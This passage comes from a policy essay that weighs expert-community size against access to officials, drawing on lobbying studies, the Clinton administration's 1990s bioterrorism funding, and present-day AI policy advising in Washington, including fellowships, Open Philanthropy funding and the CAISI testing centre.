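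The arithmetic about Congress also makes the task look too hard, because experts mainly need to reach a few committee chairs and White House staff. In the 1990s a small circle around the biologist Joshua Lederberg brought bioterrorism to the president's attention. Most additional technical researchers will never brief an official, and a larger field may air more of its disagreements in public. If the field starts to win, its opponents may organise too.

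### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

The best evidence on whether the bigger side wins comes from research on lobbying. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 federal issues for four years. The team drew a random sample of organisations from lobbying disclosure reports and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes, whereas earlier studies had concentrated on famous fights, which are unusual. Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue, even if those people never worked together.

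After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. The number of advocates on a side, counting both organisations and officials, had almost no relationship to whether that side got what it wanted. The correlation was about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect relationship, and it was not statistically significant. The team also compared opposing sides on the same issue to see how often the side with more of a given resource won.

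| Resource | Issues on which the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Allies at committee or department level | 56% | 55 |
| Recent former officials as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Finances of associations | 55% | 64 |
| Membership | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying expenditure | 52% | 64 |
| Finances of businesses | 48% | 37 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 45% | 31 |

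None of these results was statistically significant. Overall, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Leech and colleagues describe a campaign by nearly 100 business and consumer groups to abolish a 3% tax on telephone service, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The groups had money, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist and no organised opposition. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and let it wait until the session was almost over. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that made the tax cut affordable had disappeared.

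Baumgartner and colleagues found that better-resourced sides tended to work on issues with more press and government attention, though the correlation was modest (0.25) and attention barely predicted whether policy changed. A side's resources relative to its opponents' mattered more than their absolute level. Sides seeking change had a 17% chance of getting at least a modest change within two years if their relative resources were at the 20th percentile, and a 32% chance at the 80th. After four years the team could no longer detect this advantage. Large imbalances were also rare, occurring on only 19 of the 98 issues, because when one side gathered allies the other usually did the same.

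Support from the administration made a much larger difference. Sides defending an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Officials also made up about 40% of the advocates in the study. An expert community may gain more from one committed official in the right job than from another hundred researchers.

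One of the 98 issues came close to a test of expert influence. A new report found that removing sulphur from petrol would cut harmful car emissions much more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Environmentalists and car makers both supported a rule, and oil refiners had trouble arguing against the scientific consensus. The Environmental Protection Agency issued the rule, and the next administration extended it to diesel. The experts' agreement on a specific remedy seems to have been what mattered, and a small group could also have agreed on one.

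Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the lobbying study with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined more than 2,000 policy questions and found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. The two results can both be true, because Gilens and Page compared organised groups with the public, while Baumgartner and colleagues mostly compared organised groups with each other. An expert community with no organised opponent might therefore do better than the 98 issues suggest, although the telephone tax campaign had no organised opponent and still failed.

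The study also has limits as evidence about experts. It measured money, staff, members and allies, but not how much anyone knew. Every issue in the sample already had at least one lobbyist working on it, so the results can't show what happens to a risk that nobody in Washington is paid to raise. Lobbyists had worked on most of the issues for years, and the existing policy reflected earlier victories. With a new technology there may be no policy to defend, though companies can defend the absence of regulation just as hard.

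### Federal money creates experts

A large field, like a mature one, may be a result of federal attention. When Congress funds work on a problem, agencies hire people, universities start programmes and researchers move into the field for the grants. Biodefense spending rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, so a count of biosecurity experts in 2005 would probably have included many who entered the field because of that money.

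McAleese's 2025 figures show the same thing. About 135 of the 1,100 people they cover, or one in eight, worked for the British institute, the European AI Office or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. None of the three existed before 2023. Governments also fund some of the universities and non-profits on the list, so the share of jobs that depend on public money is probably higher.

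Baumgartner and colleagues found that advocacy groups decide whether to spend resources on an issue partly by judging their chances of winning and watching their rivals. People may join a field because federal policymakers already seem interested in it, even if they never receive a federal grant.

AI progress further complicates the question. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next year several governments set up AI safety institutes and McAleese's non-technical series began to rise faster. Better models probably caused much of both, so field size and government action would have risen together even if the experts had no influence.

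Governments acted on the ideas of AI risk experts while the community was small, which rules out one strong version of the size claim, that a community must be large before governments will act. In January 2023, before any of the institutes opened, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* put the number of people working directly on existential risk from AI at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and perhaps 800 more in complementary roles. The community later grew, but this did not bring a large federal staff. McAleese's 2025 list has 10 people at the US office and 75 at its British counterpart.

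The number of experts probably matters most at the beginning, when there may be nobody to describe a risk or draft a proposal, and after a decision, when an agency has to find people who can test models or inspect laboratories. Between those stages, it is little help in predicting which risks officials will take up, or when.

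## Access to decision-makers: bioterrorism in the 1990s

In January 1999 President Clinton asked Congress for nearly $1.4 billion to protect Americans against chemical and biological terrorism, more than double the spending of two years earlier (USIS Washington File, *Clinton at the National Academy of Sciences Jan. 22*, 1999). Bioterrorists had not killed anyone in the United States that century, and few people worked on the threat. In *Living Weapons*, Cieslak (2010) recalls joining the Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as a young doctor in 1996, when the literature was so sparse that he soon became an "expert". The size of the field can't explain the funding request, so access to decision-makers is the obvious candidate.

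The fullest account is *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006) by Susan Wright, a historian of science and a critic of the policy. She used government documents, memoirs, press coverage and interviews with nine people involved. For several White House scenes, she relies on the memoir of one participant, Richard Clarke, and on *Germs*, a 2001 book by three New York Times reporters.

### Five years of access without a budget

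Joshua Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize at 33 for his work on bacterial genetics, had warned about biological warfare since the 1960s. *In Memoriam* (Hughes and Drotman, 2008) credits him with advising nine presidents. He sat on the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, and had access to intelligence on the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. Gerald Epstein, who joined the White House science office in 1996, told Wright that the government had little expertise in biological warfare and that for a while almost every technical question went to Lederberg.

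For years this access achieved very little. In 1990, as war with Iraq approached, Lederberg asked Brent Scowcroft, the first President Bush's national security adviser, what would happen if Iraq used germ weapons on American civilians. The government stored some antibiotics in Washington. Lederberg then advised Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on two reports about terrorism. The second, in 1992, proposed masks, detectors and vaccines for civilians, whom the Pentagon had until then thought too difficult to protect. Neither Bush nor Congress acted on it. In 1993 Lederberg urged the Pentagon to draw up a civil defence plan with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), again without result.

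Lederberg also had allies in office. Frank Young, a microbiologist who had known him since graduate school, ran emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service. In November 1993 Young staged an exercise simulating an anthrax attack on a subway and concluded that the country's civilian defences were "woefully inadequate", but nobody above him responded. Richard Danzig, a lawyer who was under secretary of the Navy, arranged briefings on germ terrorism for the military in 1994 and 1995, but senior Pentagon officials considered the threat hypothetical and had other priorities.

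This fits poorly with the premise that access to decision-makers turns expert knowledge into a policy priority, because Lederberg had reached the national security adviser, the Pentagon and Congress's analysts, and he had a proposal ready.

### What the Tokyo attack proved

In March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and making about a thousand ill. Sarin is a chemical, but investigators learned that the cult had also tried several times to spread anthrax. Paul Pillar, then head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Wright that official interest in this kind of terrorism "just ballooned after the attack". A month later, the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, and President Clinton and his staff began to talk about what might have happened if the bombers had used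 something worse.

Richard Clarke, who handled terrorism on the National Security Council staff, called an emergency meeting and invited Young. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had never attended his counterterrorism group before. In June the administration issued a secret directive on terrorism that Clarke and his staff had drafted. Clarke added a clause declaring that nothing had higher priority than the ability to detect, prevent and manage a terrorist attack with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Some colleagues found the wording odd, since terrorists mostly used bombs and guns, but by Clarke's account nobody objected, so drafting the directive let him change policy without having to win an argument.

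The directive assigned the Public Health Service to plan the medical response. In July, Young brought together about 400 officials from four countries. Lederberg told them that Aum had crossed a threshold. William Patrick, who had developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick before the United States gave them up, said the question was no longer whether terrorists would use such weapons, "but when and where". Officials and congressional witnesses repeated versions of that statement for the rest of the decade.

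Lederberg thought the important fact about Aum was its willingness to try, but Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control specialist at the University of Maryland, thought its failure mattered more. The cult had about $1 billion and some 20 scientists with graduate degrees, and it faced a government reluctant to interfere with a religion, yet its anthrax had harmed nobody. Leitenberg told senators that this showed how hard the task would be for any small group, and that governments with weapons programmes were the greater danger. Brian Jenkins, who had directed research on political violence at the RAND Corporation, thought the attack had discredited people who believed such terrorism would never happen but had not vindicated those who thought it inevitable.

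Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar held hearings on Aum in 1995 and 1996. Nunn asked his staff to report on how well the government would cope with an attack, not how likely one was. But his aide John Sopko remembered that "we could hardly get a dime for domestic preparedness". Congress eventually authorised $42.6 million, mostly to train and equip emergency teams. A frightening event abroad and a well-placed official had changed the government's stated priorities but brought very little money.

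### Editorials, panels and a thriller

In August 1996 Lederberg published two editorials in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. One was about new infectious diseases. The other, written with the editor Annette Flanagin, argued that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, though less reliably, and that doctors could do far more for the victims of a biological attack if they had prepared for it. Lederberg had linked the two subjects since at least 1970. Natural and deliberate outbreaks called for the same disease surveillance, laboratories and drugs, so money spent on one would also help with the other. This gave health officials a reason to join a campaign that had previously been about defence.

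A special issue of JAMA followed in August 1997. Its contributors included military and civilian doctors, biologists and policy analysts, and it gave the overall impression that the profession had reached a view. Some of the evidence was weak. Danzig and his former aide Pamela Berkovsky wrote that there were "abundant" precedents for bioterrorism, but Wright found that they cited only Aum. Another contributor, Jeffrey Simon, warned that terrorists could cause hundreds of thousands or even millions of casualties. He relied on a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment calculation about attacks by states, in which an aircraft spread 100 kilograms of anthrax with high efficiency on a clear, calm night.

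Official panels soon produced similar advice. In October 1997 a Defense Science Board panel that included Lederberg and John Deutch, a former CIA director, recommended adding $1 billion to the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme. It also wanted the Pentagon to draw on biotechnology research in universities and companies. In January 1998 an Institute of Medicine committee conceded that an attack on any particular place was very unlikely, and gave special attention to measures that would be worth having even if no attack came.

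Lederberg sat on both panels, and Young's office had requested the second report. A White House official could still easily have taken these reports for independent confirmation of the danger. The Institute of Medicine committee did include Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent decades working for biological disarmament, so it was not simply a group of Lederberg's friends.

Bioterrorism came to public attention at about the same time. In November 1997 the new defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Cohen was preparing viewers for an announcement that troops would receive anthrax vaccine, and Berkovsky, who by then worked for him, had helped brief him. According to Wright, Cohen greatly overstated the effect and said nothing about how hard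 anthrax is to prepare and spread.

Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* came out that month. Its villain infects New York with a cross between smallpox and an insect virus. Patrick and Young had advised Preston, and Danzig had introduced him to people in government. At a private gathering in late December, Clinton asked Craig Venter, a scientist and entrepreneur who was sequencing genomes, whether terrorists could engineer a virus. Venter said they could and recommended the novel. Clinton read it and urged officials and members of Congress to read it too. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, told Clinton the plot was "theoretically plausible".

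Clarke remembered Clinton talking incessantly in 1995, before the novel came out, about a terrorist attack on an American city with a weapon of mass destruction. The novel gave this existing worry a plot, which specialists had helped to write. Some critics therefore give the novel too much credit when they conclude that it set federal policy. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror*, for example, traces the administration's interest to the book's place on the presidential reading list.

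### The exercise and the roundtable

In early 1998 Clarke thought most departments outside Defense still weren't taking the threat seriously. His superior, the national security adviser Sandy Berger, warned him that if they weren't interested, they would divert any new money to projects they liked better. Berger advised him to frighten the Cabinet as thoroughly as he had frightened Berger.

In March, Clarke brought together about forty senior officials, including Cabinet members, for a secret exercise. They knew only that the president wanted them to attend. William Haseltine, who ran the biotechnology company Human Genome Sciences, had supplied the scenario. In it, terrorists released an engineered virus whose early symptoms resembled smallpox, so the government would vaccinate people against the wrong disease while the victims died of an incurable haemorrhagic fever. As the virus spread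 through California and the Southwest, Clarke asked each department head what they would do. They had little idea how to identify the disease, whether to impose a quarantine or how to enforce one. Nobody discussed whether anyone could make such a virus, or whether terrorists could obtain it.

Clarke had staged the kind of crisis that, in Haas's account, shows officials how little they understand. Young's 1993 exercise had exposed much the same weakness but had no effect. The Tokyo attack and months of press coverage came between the two exercises, but the main difference was probably the audience, since the people who felt embarrassed in 1998 ran departments.

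A few weeks later, on 10 April, seven experts met Clinton at the Cabinet table. The photograph and caption in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) identify them as Lederberg, Venter, Young (the moderator), Lucy Shapiro, Thomas Monath, Jerome Hauer and Barbara Rosenberg. Clarke and his aides had chosen them with advice from Lederberg, Young, Venter and others. Young had helped Preston with *The Cobra Event*, the book Clinton had in mind when he asked the group whether such fears were plausible.

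The experts said the fears were plausible. Hauer, who managed emergencies for New York City, said the city was unprepared. Monath, a former Army virologist who worked for a vaccine company, said the country lacked the vaccines it needed. Venter pressed for more gene sequencing. Only Rosenberg, a campaigner for the Biological Weapons Convention, drew attention to strengthening the treaty. Lederberg handed the president a copy of the JAMA special issue.

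Shapiro, a Stanford microbiologist, had a short script on bioterrorism for her meeting with President Clinton. According to *The Lasker–Koshland Special Achievement Award in Medical Science awarded to Lucy Shapiro*, she departed from it to give him a long lesson on antibiotic resistance and how nature produces new pathogens. The meeting led to years of further access, and she informally advised White House staff under both Clinton and George W. Bush.

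Young then wrote up the group's advice. He had thought of asking for about $100 million a year for civilian biodefense, but Lederberg wanted at least five times as much, and the others gave way. The group asked for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. Wright describes no calculation behind any of these sums. The group also recommended defensive research on genetically modified pathogens that nobody was known to have made into weapons, though they recognised that this might alarm other countries. The public did not learn of this recommendation until *Germs* appeared in 2001.

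Critics soon pointed out that some of the advisers had a financial interest. Monath's company was short of money and seeking a Pentagon subcontract for smallpox vaccine, and Venter's business was gene sequencing, which he had recommended. Young and Lederberg later joined the scientific board of EluSys, a company founded the following month, which won an Army contract in 2000 to work on an anthrax treatment. According to Wright, everyone but Rosenberg eventually benefited through companies with biodefense contracts. These interests should have been disclosed and discussed, but they don't explain Lederberg's beliefs, which he had held for three decades before EluSys existed.

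The meeting may not have changed Clinton's mind. Steven Simon, who worked for Clarke, thought the president had already decided. In *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*, Clinton (1999) thanked Berger for putting up with his "nagging" about the subject for nearly six years. He joked that Lederberg's panel was a relief because he could now cite experts, and people no longer thought he was "just reading too many novels late at night". Clarke (1999), in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, also says that the work on unconventional attacks began at the president's bidding. Simon and Clarke both had reason to give the president credit. Still, their accounts suggest that the experts gained access partly because Clinton was already interested, and that he used them to justify a policy he already wanted.

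The experts had a clearer influence on the policy's contents. In a May 1998 speech, Clinton announced stockpiles of medicines and vaccines for civilians, stronger public health surveillance and research on new vaccines. The group had asked for the stockpile, and Lederberg had long argued for the rest. Without their recommendations, Clinton might have responded to his worries by spending the money on soldiers and police.

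### The announcement and the money

Also in May, Clinton made Clarke national coordinator for security and counterterrorism, with a seat at Cabinet-level meetings on terrorism. In June, Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against biological and chemical terrorism, and Congress approved most of it.

By then a much larger community had joined in. *About the International Conference on Emerging Infectious Diseases* records that more than 2,500 health professionals met in Atlanta in March 1998, with Lederberg as keynote speaker. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, warned there that the next pandemic could be an act of bioterrorism. In June the American Society for Microbiology, which represented some 42,000 scientists, told senators that none of the new capacity would be wasted even if no attack came. State health departments had been short of money since the 1980s,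 and preparing for bioterrorism offered a way to get some. The community's size helped the cause in Congress, but most of its members joined after the small group had persuaded the White House.

On 22 January 1999 Clinton spoke at the National Academy of Sciences, with Lederberg and Berger beside him, and announced a request for $10 billion against terrorism of all kinds. A White House fact sheet issued that day, *Keeping America Secure for the 21st Century* (1999), described defence against chemical and biological weapons as a top national security priority. Shalala told reporters that the public health system had never before been part of the national security system. Her department's share of the request was $235 million, and Congress gave the department more than that.

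| Fiscal year | HHS funding against bioterrorism |
|---|---|
| 1996 | about $7 million |
| 1997 | about $14 million |
| 1998 | $15.9 million |
| 1999 | $173.1 million |
| 2000 | $278 million |

These figures come from Wright. The first two are rough estimates by government auditors and cover all of the department's counterterrorism work. The department's funding stayed below $16 million in the three budgets after the Tokyo attack, then rose nearly elevenfold in the first budget after the exercise and the roundtable. The embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998 and a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections also worried Congress that year, so the two meetings don't fully explain the increase. But Clinton had asked for the extra money in June, before the bombings.

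### The case against

Many specialists thought the administration was exaggerating the danger of bioterrorism. Most of them studied terrorists rather than microbes, and they had a good deal of evidence for their view.

Seth Carus, of the National Defense University, examined 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century. As Wright summarises his results, 82 were ordinary crimes with personal motives, and most of another 113 were hoaxes. Only 27 were substantiated cases involving terrorists, including groups that had only threatened to use an agent or shown an interest in one. Terrorists used or tried to use an agent in five cases. Only one of those cases harmed anyone, and nobody died in it. In that case, the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated salad bars with salmonella.

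A record like this is good evidence that such attacks were rare and difficult. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the technology was improving and one successful attack could matter more than a century of failed ones. Carus told senators in 1998 that there was no public evidence of a state ever giving biological weapons to terrorists, but he also said that the country needed better defences.

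The main disagreement was over whether terrorists were capable of a major biological attack. Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened* quotes Lederberg telling a conference in February 1999 that "it's not for lack of capability" that terrorists had made so little use of germ weapons. He thought their experience and motives had held them back, and that both were changing. After consulting intelligence agencies, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded instead that terrorists without a state's help would face extraordinary difficulties in causing mass casualties with biological agents. A congressional commission under Governor James Gilmore of Virginia agreed in December 1999 that making an effective weapon was much harder than officials had told the public.

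The auditors also objected to how the government had set its budget. In 1997 they reported that more than forty agencies were working against terrorism and that nobody had based the spending on a sound assessment of the threat. In March 1999 Henry Hinton, a senior official at the audit office, told senators that the group that determined HHS's needs included only health and medical people. He still said it would be "unconscionable" to make no preparations. By September the government still had no proper assessment of the threat.

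Pillar complained that the country was neglecting the threat from ordinary explosives. He argued that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" confused the type of weapon with the number of deaths, since chemical and biological attacks had so far killed few people and explosives could kill hundreds. He recalled that practically every emergency exercise used a chemical or biological scenario. Meanwhile, al Qaeda was using bombs, which killed 224 people at the two embassies.

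Jenkins thought the reasoning was faulty because a country's weak points are infinite, so planners who start from them will always find a catastrophe, and after enough repetition it starts to look imminent. He also suggested that terrorists might be talking more about these weapons because Americans were. A letter that a reporter later found on an al Qaeda computer in Kabul supports that suggestion. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in April 1999 that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The letter suggests that the warnings did some harm, though one letter can't show how much the publicity mattered.

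The sceptics made mistakes too. Jenkins had long held that terrorists wanted a large audience more than many deaths, a view that was no longer tenable after September 2001. Bruce Hoffman, also of RAND, came closest to predicting what happened next when he warned in 1999 that the most likely attack was a small one designed to cause enormous fear.

### Why the alarming view prevailed

The dissenters also had access. Pillar attended Clarke's counterterrorism group fairly regularly, the auditors reported directly to Congress, and Leitenberg and others testified at hearings. Access therefore can't fully explain why the other side got its way.

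One difference was who spoke to the president and what he asked them. Clinton wanted to know whether an attack was plausible, which a microbiologist can answer with authority. Its likelihood depended on the aims and skills of terrorists, and none of the seven people at the roundtable specialised in those. The selection probably wasn't cynical, since Lederberg, Young and Venter recommended people they respected, and those people mostly approached the problem as they did.

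Politicians also took a greater risk by siding with the sceptics than with Lederberg. Hoffman called this the "Prudence Bushnell factor", after the ambassador to Kenya who had asked for better security before the embassy bombing and whose superiors were blamed for refusing. An official who ignores a warning may lose their career over it, but hardly anyone will notice if an official spends too much on vaccines. Hospitals, laboratories and health departments also stood to gain from what Lederberg's side proposed, whereas few organisations would benefit from the restraint and better threat assessment that the sceptics recommended.

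So access did favour the more alarming view, which was the less well-founded one on the likelihood of a mass-casualty attack. According to *Defending America in the 21st Century*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, a senior National Security Council official said that Clinton saw a 100 per cent chance of a chemical or biological attack within ten years. The anthrax letters of 2001 were such an attack, but they killed five people, and nothing known in the 1990s justified certainty that any attack would occur. Lederberg's circle was right, however, that the country was unprepared, and the auditors did not dispute this.

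Wright is more critical of the advisers. She calls the two camps "alarmism" and "skepticism", describes the policy as a bandwagon, and objects to what she sees as the militarisation of biology. She wrote after the invasion of Iraq had turned up no biological weapons, which made earlier fears about hostile states arming terrorists look less justified than they had at the time. Two of the interviewees she quotes most, Pillar and Hoffman, were sceptics, while Lederberg, Young and Danzig appear mainly through documents and other people's books. The sequence of events is well documented, but her suggestion that the advisers' judgement served their interests is harder to establish.

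She also wrote before the FBI named its suspect in the anthrax case in 2008. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a researcher at the Army's own biodefense institute and died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the American biodefense programme rather than from a hostile state or a foreign terrorist group, the two sources that Washington had feared most. That would be an argument for caution about expanding such programmes.

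The best defence of the 1990s policy is that it funded what the country would need in an anthrax attack, when laboratories have to identify the bacterium quickly and exposed people need antibiotics before they fall ill. The 1999 budget included $62 million to improve the CDC and local health services and $51 million for a stockpile of antibiotics and other medicines, so the country was better equipped to do both in 2001 than if Congress had waited. It is uncertain how many lives this saved. The health department's $278 million for 2000 was a modest share of the federal counterterrorism budget, about 3%. The sceptics' objection is stronger against the exercises and official attention devoted to biological weapons while al Qaeda was preparing a different kind of attack.

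## Access to decision-makers: who advises Washington on AI

Congress once had its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Lederberg had advised on terrorism. The office wrote about 750 reports in 23 years at the request of committee leaders. Congress closed it in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government, so when ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in late 2022, members depended largely on people who sought meetings with them.

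Congressional staff often come to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI", he told Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, set up a technology assessment team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing", but not a full replacement for Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment.

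### Witnesses and fellows

Testimony is the most visible channel. A committee hearing usually has about three witnesses, who put their views on the public record and answer questions. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation who had worked in the Biden White House, warned a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, particularly through biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Academics also testify. Dye argues in a working paper that they are useful on unfamiliar issues because their profession rewards them for studying problems that other experts avoid.

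A fellow works inside an office for a year or more, compared with a few hours for a hearing, and an outside organisation usually pays the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to do this. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) is a first-hand account of the job. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, joined a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows formed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in August 2023. Fifteen days after the interview, Wagstaff flew to Washington to work for Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

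The work included analysing other people's AI bills, meeting companies and agencies, and thinking up new legislation. One of Wagstaff's ideas was a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. Finding a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly was hard, and one office asked whether it could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and the two senators introduced the bill in July 2024. It returned in the next Congress merged with a similar bill, but without its national strategy or any money. In July 2025 it was waiting for a committee to consider it. A fellow can therefore get an idea into a Senate bill within a year, but making it a federal priority takes much more.

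Demand for fellows exceeds supply. Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, reported in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) that 35 of the 130 people it had placed since it began had become permanent congressional staff. Those 35 may matter more than the total placed, since they stay after their fellowship funding ends.

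### The argument over philanthropic money

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the most disputed programme. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct charity and gives high priority to catastrophic risks.

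Horizon's first class had 15 fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy. By the time of the Politico article, Horizon fellows worked for all three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Others worked at the House Science Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

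Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the think-tank research that officials were reading. Politico listed these grants, among others:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND, on advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
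| RAND, on biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

Think tanks also influence policy informally. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He stressed in the email that the plan was "not a RAND report", and a RAND spokesman later said Alstott had wanted it kept private because it was not yet final. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that several new, well-funded groups had also arrived that year, most of them linked to effective altruism.

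Critics objected to the focus on extinction as well as to the funding. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would turn its attention to AI only once. Both thought that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

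Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said its OpenAI grant was for safety work and had bought no shares. He added that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the big companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which counts against the theory that the network was working for the company.

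The critics have a good case on disclosure. A 2022 document said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. A funder can influence a field without screening anyone, through who hears about the programme and applies. But Fortune (2023) went too far in using the word "covertly" for the network's influence, because Horizon listed many of the fellows' names and placements on its website. The network also didn't get its way on policy. Congress didn't enact licensing, and one AI measure it did pass, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with intimate images posted without consent, the kind of present harm the critics wanted Congress to address.

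The dispute has since extended to Anthropic's allies. Crozier (2026) argues in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that they are backing organisations that warn about AI. Officials have reason to check a warning when they know who paid for it, but they can't tell from the funding whether the warning is right.

### The government's own testers

Officials would depend less on outsiders if the government could examine frontier models itself. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to do that. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models, including unreleased ones, under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding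 Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The centre is small and has had a bad year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives its funding as $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, which it also considers too little. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares the $10 million with the British institute's budget, which is about eight times larger.

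Collin Burns left as the centre's director in April 2026, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned three months later. The head of NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has run it since.

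In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wanted publication to resume where possible. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing research. Two former officials also said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could now alter or suppress results. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

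Expertise within government doesn't guarantee access either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the White House's first response to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose capabilities had made officials worry about cyberattacks. It names the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and White House staff among the officials involved in discussions. CAISI's duties have no basis in statute, so officials can leave CAISI out of such discussions.

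A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would require.

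### When the experts work for the companies

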